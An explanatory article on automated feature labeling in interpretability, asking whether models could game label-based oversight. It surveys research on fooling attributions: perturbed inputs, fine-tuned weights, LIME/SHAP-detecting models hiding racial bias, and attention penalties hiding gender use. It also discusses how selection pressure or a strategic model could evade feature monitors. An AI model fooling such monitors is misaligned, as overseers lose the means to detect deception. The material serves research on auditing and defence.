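# Could a trained model game the automated feature labels used to oversee it?

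## What is automated feature labeling, and how could it oversee a model?

Automated feature labeling uses one language model to write short descriptions of what the internal parts of another model respond to. It belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers first wrote these descriptions by hand, but a large model has far too many parts for that. In 2023 they began using language models instead, and the price has since fallen to a few hundred dollars per million descriptions.

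Much of the interest in automated labeling comes from safety. A developer may be unable to tell from a model's answers alone whether it deceives its users, pursues a hidden goal or behaves well only because it has recognized a test. Descriptions of the model's internal workings would give an overseer (whoever is responsible for catching such behavior) more evidence. But training shapes those workings as well as the answers, so it could in principle produce a model that behaves harmfully even though its descriptions look harmless. How likely that is depends a good deal on how the descriptions are produced.

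### Activations, neurons and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the lists, and the resulting numbers feed into the next layer. These numbers are the model's activations. They change with every input, while the model's weights stay fixed after training. A neuron is one slot in a layer's list. In their survey of labeling methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) count a neuron as active, or firing, when its number is above zero.

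Neurons in language models rarely seem to stand for just one thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several concepts is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. An activation made of *n* numbers is a point in a space with *n* axes, one per neuron. A concept can be any direction in that space, not just an axis. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons, with some interference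 between them. Interference is less of a problem for rare concepts, because two of them seldom occur together. In one experiment, a network had two dimensions in which to store five concepts. When all five were common, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Each neuron then responds to several concepts, so the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats these "polysemantic" neurons as possibly an efficient code and not necessarily a failure of training.

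Mixed neurons can also appear without such a squeeze. In a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues, a model has one neuron that is either on or off, and each of four equally common contexts is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only in the first context, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among the other three, for an average loss (the prediction error that training reduces) of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in the first two contexts, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training will favor the mixed neuron because its loss is lower, and the loss doesn't take into account whether a person could describe the neuron.

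So researchers look for better units than neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned list:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is a number, zero or more, for how strongly that direction is present. One half of the SAE computes the f's from x, and the other half rebuilds x by multiplying each direction by its f and adding the results to b. Training penalizes the squared difference between x and the rebuilt version, and also the total size of the f's, which pushes most of them to zero. The resulting directions are candidate features. For labeling, a feature is a neuron or direction that researchers treat as standing for one concept. The words "treat as" are needed because Elhage and colleagues weighed three definitions of a feature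 without firmly committing to any, and Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic on whether networks are really made of features.

The method seems to help. Bricken and colleagues turned a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features, including one for Arabic script, one for DNA sequences and one for Hebrew. One author then rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not even form a guess about it, while the median sample from a feature scored 12 on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable. However, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction kept only 79 percent of what the layer contributed to prediction. The features don't capture what the model computes in the other 21 percent, so nobody can label it.

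### From a feature to a label

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the labeling method at OpenAI. It used GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, to describe all 307,200 neurons in the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The model being explained, here GPT-2 XL, is usually called the subject model, and the model writing the descriptions, here GPT-4, is called the labeler. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) later presented an open-source version for SAE features and applied it to millions of them from the open models Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

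Both pipelines begin by running a labeling corpus, a large sample of text, through the subject model and recording how strongly each feature fires on each token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) report in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* that OpenAI's corpus had 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, or about 3.8 million tokens. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text. The size of the corpus matters because the labeler has nothing to describe if a feature never fires on it. In the larger of the Gemma SAEs, with about 131,000 features per layer, 15 percent of features never fired on any of the 10 million tokens. When Paulo and colleagues fed in the text in longer stretches, only 5 percent never fired.

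The next step is to choose which excerpts to show the labeler. Bills and colleagues used the top-activating examples, the five excerpts on which a neuron fired most strongly. Paulo and colleagues showed the labeler 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each and compared several ways of picking them. For one feature, the strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range of activation led to a broader label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and this label predicted the feature's behavior much better. For another feature, the strongest examples were more useful because they were plainly about food and leftovers, while the mixed sample produced a useless label about prepositions and articles. On average, the wider samples did better by a few points.

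The labeler then gets the excerpts with the active tokens marked, and an instruction to describe what they have in common. In one worked example from Paulo and colleagues' prompt, the marked phrases are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". The sample answer, a single line that serves as the label, is that the feature fires on common idioms in text with positive sentiment. At this stage the whole process costs about $200 per million features.

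### How researchers score a label

The last step is to test the label, since it may be wrong. Bills and colleagues did this by simulation. They gave a language model the label and some new text, but not the real activations, and had it predict how strongly the feature would fire on each token. The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. It is 1 when their patterns match perfectly and around 0 when the label is useless.

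Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 6 and the simulator predicts 0, 1, 9, 0, 5. The averages are 2.8 and 3. The deviations from these averages, multiplied token by token, sum to 60. The squared deviations sum to 60.8 for the real values and 62 for the predictions. The score is the correlation, 60 / √(60.8 × 62), or about 0.98. If the label were too broad and the simulator predicted 9 instead of 1 on the second token, the score would fall to about 0.54. Doubling every prediction would not change the score, because correlation does not depend on scale.

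By this measure, the first labels were mostly poor. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, about a third of one percent of the total, scored at least 0.8, and that most of these were not very interesting. When Lee and colleagues reran the method on randomly chosen neurons, with GPT-4 as labeler and a weaker model as simulator, the average score was 0.12. The neurons themselves were part of the problem. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes on the method by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), cites an experiment in which Bills and colleagues looked for directions that would be easier to explain than neurons. They alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label better. In one layer, this raised the average score from 0.147 to 0.718 without any change to the subject model.

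Simulation takes a lot of compute, and it can give high scores to labels that are too broad. A 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the Paulo pipeline, gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the label mentions only "stop", a simulator that marks every "stop" can still reach a high correlation. A label that mentions only "don't stop" is too narrow and misses half the cases. The group proposed treating a label as a yes-or-no classifier and checking it for both kinds of error. In detection, the scoring model reads whole excerpts and decides, from the label alone, which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, it reads excerpts with certain tokens marked and decides whether the marks are in the right place.

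Paulo and colleagues tested each label on 100 excerpts where the feature fired and 100 where it did not, so guessing would be right about half the time. The median label for the large Gemma SAE scored 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while labels shuffled randomly among features scored 0.51 on both. Scores were higher for Llama, at 0.81 and 0.83, and lower for Gemma's plain neurons, at 0.62 and 0.59, even when the researchers counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token. Human-written labels did about as well as machine-written ones. These scores are respectable for an inexpensive method, but a classifier that errs on roughly a quarter of a balanced test is not reliable enough to serve as an alarm system.

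Different tests can also give the same label very different scores. A label about web addresses that contain query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation, because the scorer could easily recognize a web address but the simulator couldn't predict which part of the address would activate the feature. Another label, about verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection, because it identified the right words but was vague about where they occur. Interpreting a label's score therefore requires knowing which test produced it.

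All of these tests have two limits. They rely on a language model as judge, and Feldhus and Kopf point out that a high score may reflect the simulator's skill at spotting patterns more than the quality of the label. They also test only what makes a feature fire, not how it affects the model's output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model more likely to write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of the text that triggers it. For such cases they added an intervention score, which artificially strengthens the feature and checks whether the text the model then writes fits the label.

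An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible if it sounds right. Feldhus and Kopf conclude that explanations from language models are more plausible than other kinds but are not guaranteed to be faithful. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) sets two requirements for the GPT-2 labels to be faithful. The neuron should fire on all text that refers to the label's concept and on no other text, and it should carry the concept's influence through the model. Even the labels with the highest confidence often failed to meet these requirements.

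### How a label differs from an attribution

Attribution, an older kind of explanation, takes one prediction and assigns each input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, a share of the credit for it. (These features are parts of the model's input, not the internal features of an SAE.) Gradient methods calculate how sensitive the prediction is to a very small change in each input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's prediction for each, and fits a simple linear model whose weights become the shares. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, averaging the difference each input makes over every possible order of adding the inputs.

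If a bank's model turns down a loan, an attribution might put most of the credit on the applicant's income and a little on the postcode. It holds for that applicant and no one else. A label, such as "mentions of missed payments", belongs to a component and has to hold for every input the model will ever meet. That is a much larger promise, and it rests on softer ground: an attribution comes out of a formula applied to the model itself, while a label is another model's summary of a few dozen excerpts. Still, each compresses a great deal of computation into very little, which means that quite different models can end up with the same explanation. (Some newer methods drop the fixed list of features and describe a whole activation in free text, natural language autoencoders among them.)

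### What an overseer could do with labels

If every feature has a label, an overseer can start by searching the labels for terms such as "deception", "concealment" or "being tested", and then read the excerpts behind each match. SAEs trained on larger models yield features that respond to lying, deception and power-seeking. Finding such a feature is little evidence by itself that the model is lying, because the feature may also fire when the model recognizes a lie in a crime novel it is summarizing.

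Once the overseer has picked some features, it can watch them while the model is in use. Software runs the SAE on the model's activations and raises an alert when a chosen feature passes a threshold. Bricken and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the things a good set of features would allow, and Anthropic's short companion piece, *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, expresses the hope of monitoring and steering models "from the inside". But a monitor has to work on off-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike those the model meets in ordinary use, because a model may well misbehave on exactly those. OpenAI warned from the start that its labels describe a correlation in the text the researchers happened to use, so even a label with a high score could do very badly on unfamiliar text. The company said that it eventually aimed to detect safety problems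 before and after deployment, but that this was still a long way off.

An overseer can also use labels to compare a model before and after a round of training, by running the same prompts through both versions and reading the labels of the features whose activity changed most. If a feature labeled "flattery" fires twice as often after a model has trained on customer ratings, somebody should look into it. However, the labels were written for the old model, so an overseer who keeps them assumes that each feature's direction still means the same thing. An overseer who instead trains and labels a new SAE has to match its features to the old ones. This matching can work, at least in small models. Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer models from different random starting points and found closely matching features across them, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two Arabic-script features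 and 0.92 between the two DNA features.

### Gaming

In all of these uses, the overseer looks at the label, not at what the model computes. Gaming here means a change in the subject model that makes its explanations look better to an overseer without improving the model's behavior. The change need not be intentional, and it can come about in quite different ways.

A label can mislead by accident. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a reader's notes on a later Anthropic study, describes a feature named after the Golden Gate Bridge. The bridge dominates the feature's strongest examples, but most of the time when the feature fires, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. The author worries that names like this give a false sense of security. If an ordinary round of training shifted the weaker activations of such a feature toward something worrying but left the strongest examples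 alone, a labeler who saw only the strongest examples would write the same innocent label as before.

Selection pressure is the tendency of training to favor whatever earns reward, including internals that an overseer's tool labels as harmless. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its "deception" feature fires, training can lower the penalty by making the model deceive less or by moving the deceptive computation onto directions that the feature doesn't cover. The penalty is equally small either way. This can happen without the model having any notion of an overseer, just as the single neuron in the calculation by Bricken and colleagues became polysemantic without a motive. Even without a formal penalty, a company that trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the cleanest labels is also applying selection pressure, though more slowly.

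Gaming the labels strategically would require much more of a model. It would have to represent the fact that someone reads its internals, have a goal that the reading threatens, and have enough control over its own activations to change how they look. Whether a given model has all of that is an empirical question, and it is harder to answer than whether training can influence a label.

What an overseer should do depends on this distinction. Adding text to the labeling corpus will tend to correct an accidental error, because no pressure brings the error back. Under selection pressure, training adapts to the improved label too, so it matters a great deal whether the label ever feeds into training. A strategic model might produce good results during an inspection only because it is being inspected.

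## How were attribution explanations made to mislead?

Between 2017 and 2021, several research groups showed that an attribution can change almost completely while the model's predictions stay the same. They worked mostly with image classifiers and with models that make yes-or-no decisions from a table of facts about a person. They caused these changes deliberately to test how far an auditor could trust such explanations. The studies are old and used small models, but they remain the best-documented cases of explanations improving without any improvement in the model's behavior.

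Baniecki and Biecek (2023), in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, surveyed more than 50 papers and sorted the attacks by what the attacker changes. An attacker can change an input slightly so that the prediction stays the same but the explanation differs. An attacker can also change the model's weights so that its predictions stay the same across a whole dataset but the explanations differ. Changing an input misleads people about that one input, but changing the weights, as training does, can mislead an auditor about every input.

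### Changed inputs

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) ran what Baniecki and Biecek count as the first attack of this kind. They targeted saliency maps, which show an attribution as an image that is brighter where pixels get more credit. They took 512 photographs that a classifier had labeled correctly and changed each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes to disturb the map as much as possible without altering the predicted label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, the changes moved the credit from the truck to a cloud above it.

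Even when Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel by 8 levels, less than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000, although the overall shape of the maps stayed much the same. They also tested explanations that identify the training examples behind a prediction. After a small change to the input, only two of the five most influential examples stayed in the top five on average. In one case, the classifier became more confident that the image showed a sunflower, but the explanation now pointed to pictures of roses.

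Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that they could choose what the new map would look like. They altered a photograph of a dog so that its map matched that of a cat photograph, and altered another image so that its map spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". This worked for six attribution methods and gave comparable results on four kinds of network. The predicted class never changed, and the network's outputs typically moved by only about 0.001.

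The network's geometry explains this. Inputs that give the same output form a contour, like a line of equal height on a map, or a surface when the input has many numbers. The gradient is always at right angles to the contour, so moving along the contour leaves the output unchanged but turns the gradient wherever the contour bends. Moving a distance of 0.1 turns the gradient by about half a degree on a circular contour with a radius of 10, and by 57 degrees on one with a radius of 0.1.

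Dombrowski and colleagues turned this picture into a bound:

change in explanation ≤ κ × s ≤ β × C × s

The explanation here is the gradient, scaled to length 1. The distance between the two inputs, measured along the contour surface, is s. The sharpest curvature in the neighborhood is κ, which for a circle is one divided by the radius. C is a constant that depends on the network's weights, and β describes how abruptly the network's units switch on. Most image classifiers use units that output zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line, which puts a kink at the threshold. The contours of such a network are flat pieces joined at corners, and at a corner the curvature has no upper limit. The bound holds for a version with rounded kinks, and a smaller β means rounder kinks and a tighter bound. (One family of repairs builds on this.)

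The inequality sets an upper limit on how much the explanation can change. A large κ allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. The distance s is measured along the surface, so if the surface is folded, s can be large even between two almost identical images, just as two towns on either side of a mountain ridge can be close on a map but far apart by road.

The number of pixels also affects how easily an explanation can be disturbed. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed a simple model that multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a curve. If every pixel may change by at most ε, the largest relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If there are 100 equal positive weights whose squares add up to 1, each weight is 0.1 and they sum to 10. With 10,000 such weights, each is 0.01 and they sum to 100, so the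 largest relative change is ten times as big for the same limit on each pixel. In this simple model, the same disturbance also shifts the prediction, but in deeper networks the changes that most disturb the explanation are largely separate from those that most disturb the prediction. This is why an attacker can change the explanation while keeping the prediction, or the reverse.

Ghorbani and colleagues added a qualification that also applies to much of the later work. A gradient measures how sensitive the network is at one exact input, and it measured this correctly before and after the change. The network is sensitive to different pixels at two inputs that look the same to us, so it is a mistake to read either map as a general account of why the network classified the image as a truck.

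### Changed weights

Altering inputs is of limited use against an auditor who chooses them, so a developer who wants to mislead that auditor has to change the model. *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (Heo, Joo and Moon, 2019) describes a hypothetical developer who discovers that an income predictor relies on race and, instead of removing the bias, retrains the model until the explanation no longer shows it.

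They tested the idea by fine-tuning finished models, which means training them a little further, on a loss with two parts:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The classification loss is low when the predictions are right, and the explanation loss is low when the attribution looks the way the researchers want. λ sets how much the explanation loss counts. Fine-tuning therefore selects directly for the explanation the researchers want. On a standard dataset for predicting income, the original classifier's attributions gave a lot of weight to race and sex. After fine-tuning, they gave almost none to either, and accuracy was essentially the same.

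Heo and colleagues ran their main experiments on three image classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121) with ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They trained the classifiers to mislead two attribution methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes credit backward through the network one layer at a time. Grad-CAM combines gradients with activations near the end of the network and gives a coarser map. The researchers tried to move the credit to the border of the picture, to remove it from the pixels that originally had most of it, or to shift the center of the map as far as possible. The manipulation succeeded on more than half of 10,000 test images in 17 of the 18 combinations of classifier, method and goal, and on over 95 percent in several. The researchers chose the thresholds for success, so the exact percentages matter less than the overall pattern.

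The manipulation reduced the models' accuracy. ResNet50 had classified 76.1 percent of the test images correctly, and its manipulated versions scored between 73.0 and 75.9 percent. VGG19 fell from 72.4 percent to between 70.4 and 72.1, and DenseNet121 from 74.4 to between 71.7 and 73.7. An auditor who had the original model might notice a loss of two points, but without it the manipulated model would look like an ordinary classifier.

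Making an explanation wrong in a specific way was harder. Heo and colleagues made pictures containing both an elephant and a fire truck, and tried to swap the two explanations so that the evidence for "elephant" would appear on the truck. The swap worked against LRP about 95 percent of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50 and never on DenseNet121.

Training a model to mislead one attribution method sometimes misled others too, but how often depended on the method targeted. When Heo and colleagues trained ResNet50 to push LRP's credit to the border of the image, they succeeded on 83 percent of images. Grad-CAM's credit also moved there on 42 percent, and the plain gradient's on 81 percent. When they targeted Grad-CAM instead, they succeeded on 97 percent, but LRP's credit moved on less than 1 percent and the gradient's on none. All three methods use gradients in some form,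 which probably explains why the manipulation carries over at all. The researchers had no explanation for why it carries over so much better from LRP than from Grad-CAM.

Heo and colleagues found that fine-tuning one of the manipulated networks had changed its map but not the pixels it relied on, so the new map was inaccurate. They tested this by disturbing pixels step by step, starting with those that a map ranked highest, and recording how fast the classifier's score fell. When they followed the original map, the scores of the original and manipulated classifiers fell in almost the same way. When they followed the manipulated map, the scores fell more slowly than when they picked pixels at random.

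### Models that treat test inputs differently

LIME and SHAP work from a model's predictions on altered copies of an input, without using its weights or gradients. These copies are often unlike anything in the real data. LIME adds random noise to every column of a record, and SHAP replaces some columns with values from elsewhere in the dataset. Either method can produce an impossible record, such as one for a 20-year-old with thirty years of work experience.

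In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) exploited the difference between real records and LIME's altered copies, which they found easy to tell apart. A model can therefore apply one rule to records that look real and another to records that look like an explanation method's copies. LIME's explanation then reflects the rule for the copies, even though the model applies the other rule to real people.

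The researchers tried this on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, that the news organization ProPublica collected to study a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. About half of the defendants were African-American. The researchers wrote a discriminatory rule based only on race, which predicted high risk for every African-American defendant and low risk for everyone else. For records that looked artificial, they added a harmless rule based on an invented column unrelated to race.

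LIME's explanations no longer revealed the model's reliance on race. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of -0.42 and every other column zero before the attack, but afterward it gave race zero and the invented column 0.42. The invented column ranked first on every test record, and race ranked second or third no more often than irrelevant columns did. The model's predictions for real records still agreed with the racist rule 100 percent of the time.

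SHAP was somewhat harder to fool than LIME. The manipulation removed race from first place on 84 percent of the COMPAS records, and on 67 percent when the harmless rule used two invented columns. SHAP's credits must add up to the difference between this prediction and an average one. When no single column accounts for that difference, the credit is spread over several, including race. The manipulated model also agreed with the racist rule on only 91 percent of real records, because it sometimes misclassified real records as artificial. Agreement was 75 percent on a dataset about crime in US communities and 80 percent on one about German loan applicants. In those cases, hiding the bias from SHAP also removed part of it, so they are weaker evidence than the LIME result.

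The trick depends on how well the model's detector recognizes artificial records. Slack and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which is 1 when the detector catches every artificial record and raises no false alarms. LIME was very easy to fool once the detector scored above 0.8. SHAP's explanations began to shift at about 0.45, but fooling SHAP completely required a nearly perfect detector. A model built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP.

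This work shows what an auditor can miss, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models. Slack and colleagues assembled theirs from a biased rule, a harmless rule and a detector, each made separately. Their result still shows that an explanation can mislead even when it relies only on the model's behavior. The explanation has to rely on behavior that matters, and predictions for people who don't exist matter only to the auditor.

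A follow-up paper, *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), extended the point to counterfactual explanations. These describe what would have to change for a rejected applicant to get a favorable decision, such as a somewhat higher income. A program usually finds the answer by making small changes that improve the result, and it stops when no small change helps. Where it stops depends on where it starts, so a slightly different starting point can lead to a different answer.

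The researchers trained models on the US crime data so that the changes required for a favorable decision looked equally large for both groups. With the best-known search method, the average required change was 35.7 for the protected group and 35.3 for the other. When the researchers added a small fixed shift to the unprotected group's records, that group's average fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of its original size. The models' accuracy stayed within one percent of normal. An auditor who tested the original records would have found the model fair, while its owner could use the shift to give the unprotected group a far easier way to a favorable decision. The effect was smaller with three other search methods, which showed reductions by a factor of 2.3 to 4.5, and one of them showed a gap between the groups even before the shift.

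### What training leaves undetermined

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) gave the most general account of why an explanation can be changed so much without changing the model's predictions, using a bank as an example.

The bank scores loan applicants by gender and income. Gender is 1 for men and -1 for women, and income is on a comparable scale:

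score = 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income

The weights are the gradient, so a gradient explanation exposes the discrimination at once. Now the bank adds a column for taxes paid. Suppose everyone pays a flat 40 percent, so that 0.4 × income - taxes is zero for every applicant. The bank can add any multiple of this zero to the score without affecting a single decision. If it adds 1,000 times the zero, the formula becomes:

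score = 0.9 × gender + 400.1 × income - 1,000 × taxes

A woman with an income of 1 pays taxes of 0.4. Her score is -0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8 under the old formula and -0.9 + 400.1 - 400 = -0.8 under the new one. The bank discriminates exactly as before, but the explanation now attributes nearly all of the decision to income and taxes and very little to gender.

The new explanation is correct in a narrow sense, because the score would collapse if somebody's taxes rose while their income stayed fixed. But under a flat tax that never happens. The gradient measures how the model would respond to a change that no applicant can undergo, and the reader mistakes it for a description of how the model treats applicants.

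Anders and colleagues then proved a similar result that applies far beyond this example. Real data usually occupies a small part of the space of possible inputs. A grid of random pixels almost never looks like a shoe, and relatively few of the possible changes to a picture of a shoe produce another picture of clothing. Suppose each input consists of D numbers, but only d independent directions lead from any real input to other realistic inputs. The realistic inputs then form a d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, as a sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a three-dimensional room.

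A model's predictions on the data determine how its output changes from one realistic input to the next, so they fix its gradient along the surface but not across it. The theorem states that for any classifier and any target explanation, there is another classifier that makes identical predictions everywhere on the surface and whose explanation matches the target with an average squared error of at most d/D.

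The last step of the proof bounds the average squared error between the gradient and the target, after both are scaled so that each of their D components lies between -0.5 and 0.5. The d components along the surface can't be changed, and each contributes a squared error of at most 1. The other D - d components can match the target exactly, so the average over all D is at most d/D. For a picture with 784 pixels and, say, 20 realistic directions, that is less than 0.026. The harder part is to show that a smooth function with all these properties exists, which Anders and colleagues did with tools from differential geometry. They proved the result for the gradient, the gradient multiplied by the input, and a version of LRP.

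A proof that such a classifier exists doesn't guarantee that training can find it, so the researchers tested this on three standard sets of small images. They trained networks to keep their predictions while producing explanation maps in the shape of the number 42. The maps had a similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps under three gradient-based methods.

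The argument also implies that an explanation may be untrue even when nobody has manipulated the model. If training doesn't determine the gradient across the data surface, then in an ordinary model that part of the gradient is more or less accidental. Anders and colleagues regard it as noise left over from the random start of training. An attacker who manipulates the model replaces this noise with something of their choosing.

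### Gradients and attention in language models

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) showed the same problem in text models in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*. They combined BERT, a 2018 language model that was then the standard basis for text classifiers, with a small second network. The second network gave all possible answers about the same score, so it had almost no effect on predictions. But the researchers had trained it to have very large gradients on words of their choice.

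A function with one input shows how this is possible. The slope of f(x) = x is 1 everywhere. Adding a fine ripple, 0.001 × sin(10,000x), never changes the output by more than 0.001. But the ripple's own slope varies between -10 and 10, so the slope of the sum varies between -9 and 11. Someone who looked only at the slope would see mostly the ripple, which is too small to notice in the output.

The combined model was about as accurate as the original. In judging whether film reviews were positive, BERT scored 92.7 percent, and the versions with a second network scored 92.8 and 92.2 percent. The combined and original models gave the same answer on 99 percent of reviews, and on 98 percent of examples in a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. But their explanations differed. The table shows how often each attribution method ranked the first word of a film review as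 most important when Wang and colleagues had designed the second network to make first words look important.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8.3% | 7.9% | 2.2% |
| Combined | 99.5% | 98.3% | 2.8% |
| Combined, after damping the original's own gradients | 99.7% | 98.9% | 47.8% |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over several noisy copies of the input. Integrated Gradients adds up the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one, and it resists manipulation because the ripple's ups and downs cancel along the way. Between 0 and 1, the average slope of the rippled function is within 0.001 of the true slope. SmoothGrad's noise apparently stayed too close to the original input to have the same effect here, though SmoothGrad was harder to fool in the image experiments by Heo and colleagues. Fooling it convincingly lowered the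 model's accuracy by about 10 points, even on a lenient measure that accepts the right answer anywhere in the model's top five.

Integrated Gradients isn't safe in general either, since Anders and colleagues fooled it and two other methods with a single network. It does have implementation invariance, which Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define as giving identical attributions to models that compute the same function. But the models must agree on all inputs, not only on real photographs. The method's path from a blank image to a photograph passes through faded pictures unlike those in the data. Two models that agree on every real photograph can disagree on these pictures and so get different attributions.

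Wang and colleagues also used the second network to raise the ranking of stop words, such as "the" and "of", which carry little meaning. A stop word then ranked first in 97 percent of film reviews, up from 14 percent. On the harder task of finding the answer to a question in a passage, the figure rose only from 12 to 41 percent, and the share of exactly correct answers fell from 77.0 to 73.4 percent. They then tested a classifier that labeled biographies as a surgeon's or a physician's, which they had deliberately trained on data with few female surgeons and few male physicians. In the original classifier, words such as "he" and "her" received 15 percent more credit than the average word. After the researchers added a second network that they had trained for film reviews and left unchanged, the same words received 56 percent less than average. An auditor looking for gender bias with the plain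 gradient would have been reassured, although Integrated Gradients still showed the bias.

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, targeted a different kind of evidence, attention weights. Many language models use attention, a mechanism that computes how much information to take from each word. Because these weights add up to 1, they look like a ready-made attribution, and researchers often read them that way. Pruthi and colleagues penalized models during training for putting attention on words an auditor might object to.

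They too used biographies of surgeons and physicians, with data that encouraged the models to rely on gender. Before the penalty, BERT's attention heads, the parts that compute attention, put an average of 13.9 percent of their attention on gender words, and the head that focused on them most put 99.7 percent. With the penalty, both figures fell below 0.001 percent, and accuracy stayed at about 97 percent.

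A simpler task showed that a model can still use gendered words while giving them almost no attention. Pruthi and colleagues labeled Wikipedia biographies as male or female based only on the pronouns in them. With the pronouns masked, BERT reached 72.8 percent accuracy. With the pronouns present and attention to them penalized, it reached 99.9 percent while giving them less than 0.001 percent of its attention. It could only have reached that score by using the pronouns.

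The manipulated explanations misled the people who saw them. Three graduate students looked at 50 biographies for each version of the explanation, with the words highlighted according to attention. They thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the predictions when they saw the original weights and none when they saw the manipulated ones, although the model relied on gender in both cases. They rated the manipulated highlights nearly as trustworthy as the originals, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

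The researchers specified only the penalty, not how the models would keep using the forbidden words. In networks that carry information along as they read a text word by word, information about a pronoun moved into the representations of neighboring words before attention was computed. When the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero, such a network still labeled more than 99 percent of the biographies correctly. A simpler network, which could not pass information between words, fell to about 50 percent under the same test. Training had instead made the numbers that represent pronouns in this network much larger, so that even a tiny attention weight let enough information through. On tasks such as reversing a sequence of words, models that differed only in their random starting point developed different workarounds.

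The workarounds seem to need some spare capacity. In one task, the researchers attached an unrelated sentence to each film review and penalized attention on the review itself. BERT kept its accuracy of about 90 percent, but a smaller network dropped from 76.9 to 61.0 percent and the simplest one from 70.7 to 48.4, which is no better than guessing. If this pattern holds generally, larger models have more ways to satisfy a penalty on an explanation while keeping the behavior the penalty was meant to remove.

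### Many models with the same behavior

These cases were possible because a model's behavior on real data doesn't determine its explanation. Heo and colleagues drew two boundaries between the same two groups of points. Both separate the groups almost equally well, but they run in different directions near the points, so their gradients differ. A large network has far more such alternatives than a drawing can show.

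Each method described here depends on more than a model's predictions for realistic inputs. Gradients depend on the slope of the function, including its slope toward unrealistic inputs. LIME and SHAP depend on predictions for invented records. Attention depends on which of several internal routes the information takes. All of these can vary while the predictions for realistic inputs stay the same, so two models with identical predictions can get different explanations, and someone can make an explanation look better without changing the model's behavior on those inputs. The same may be true of written labels, since a label also describes more than a model's answers.

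Heo and colleagues trained their models on a classification loss plus λ times an explanation loss. If two models have the same classification loss, the one with the better-looking explanation has the lower total loss, however small λ is. Even a weak incentive on the explanation can therefore decide between models that classify equally well. In practice the classification losses are rarely exactly equal, and the accuracy that the models lost is a measure of that difference.

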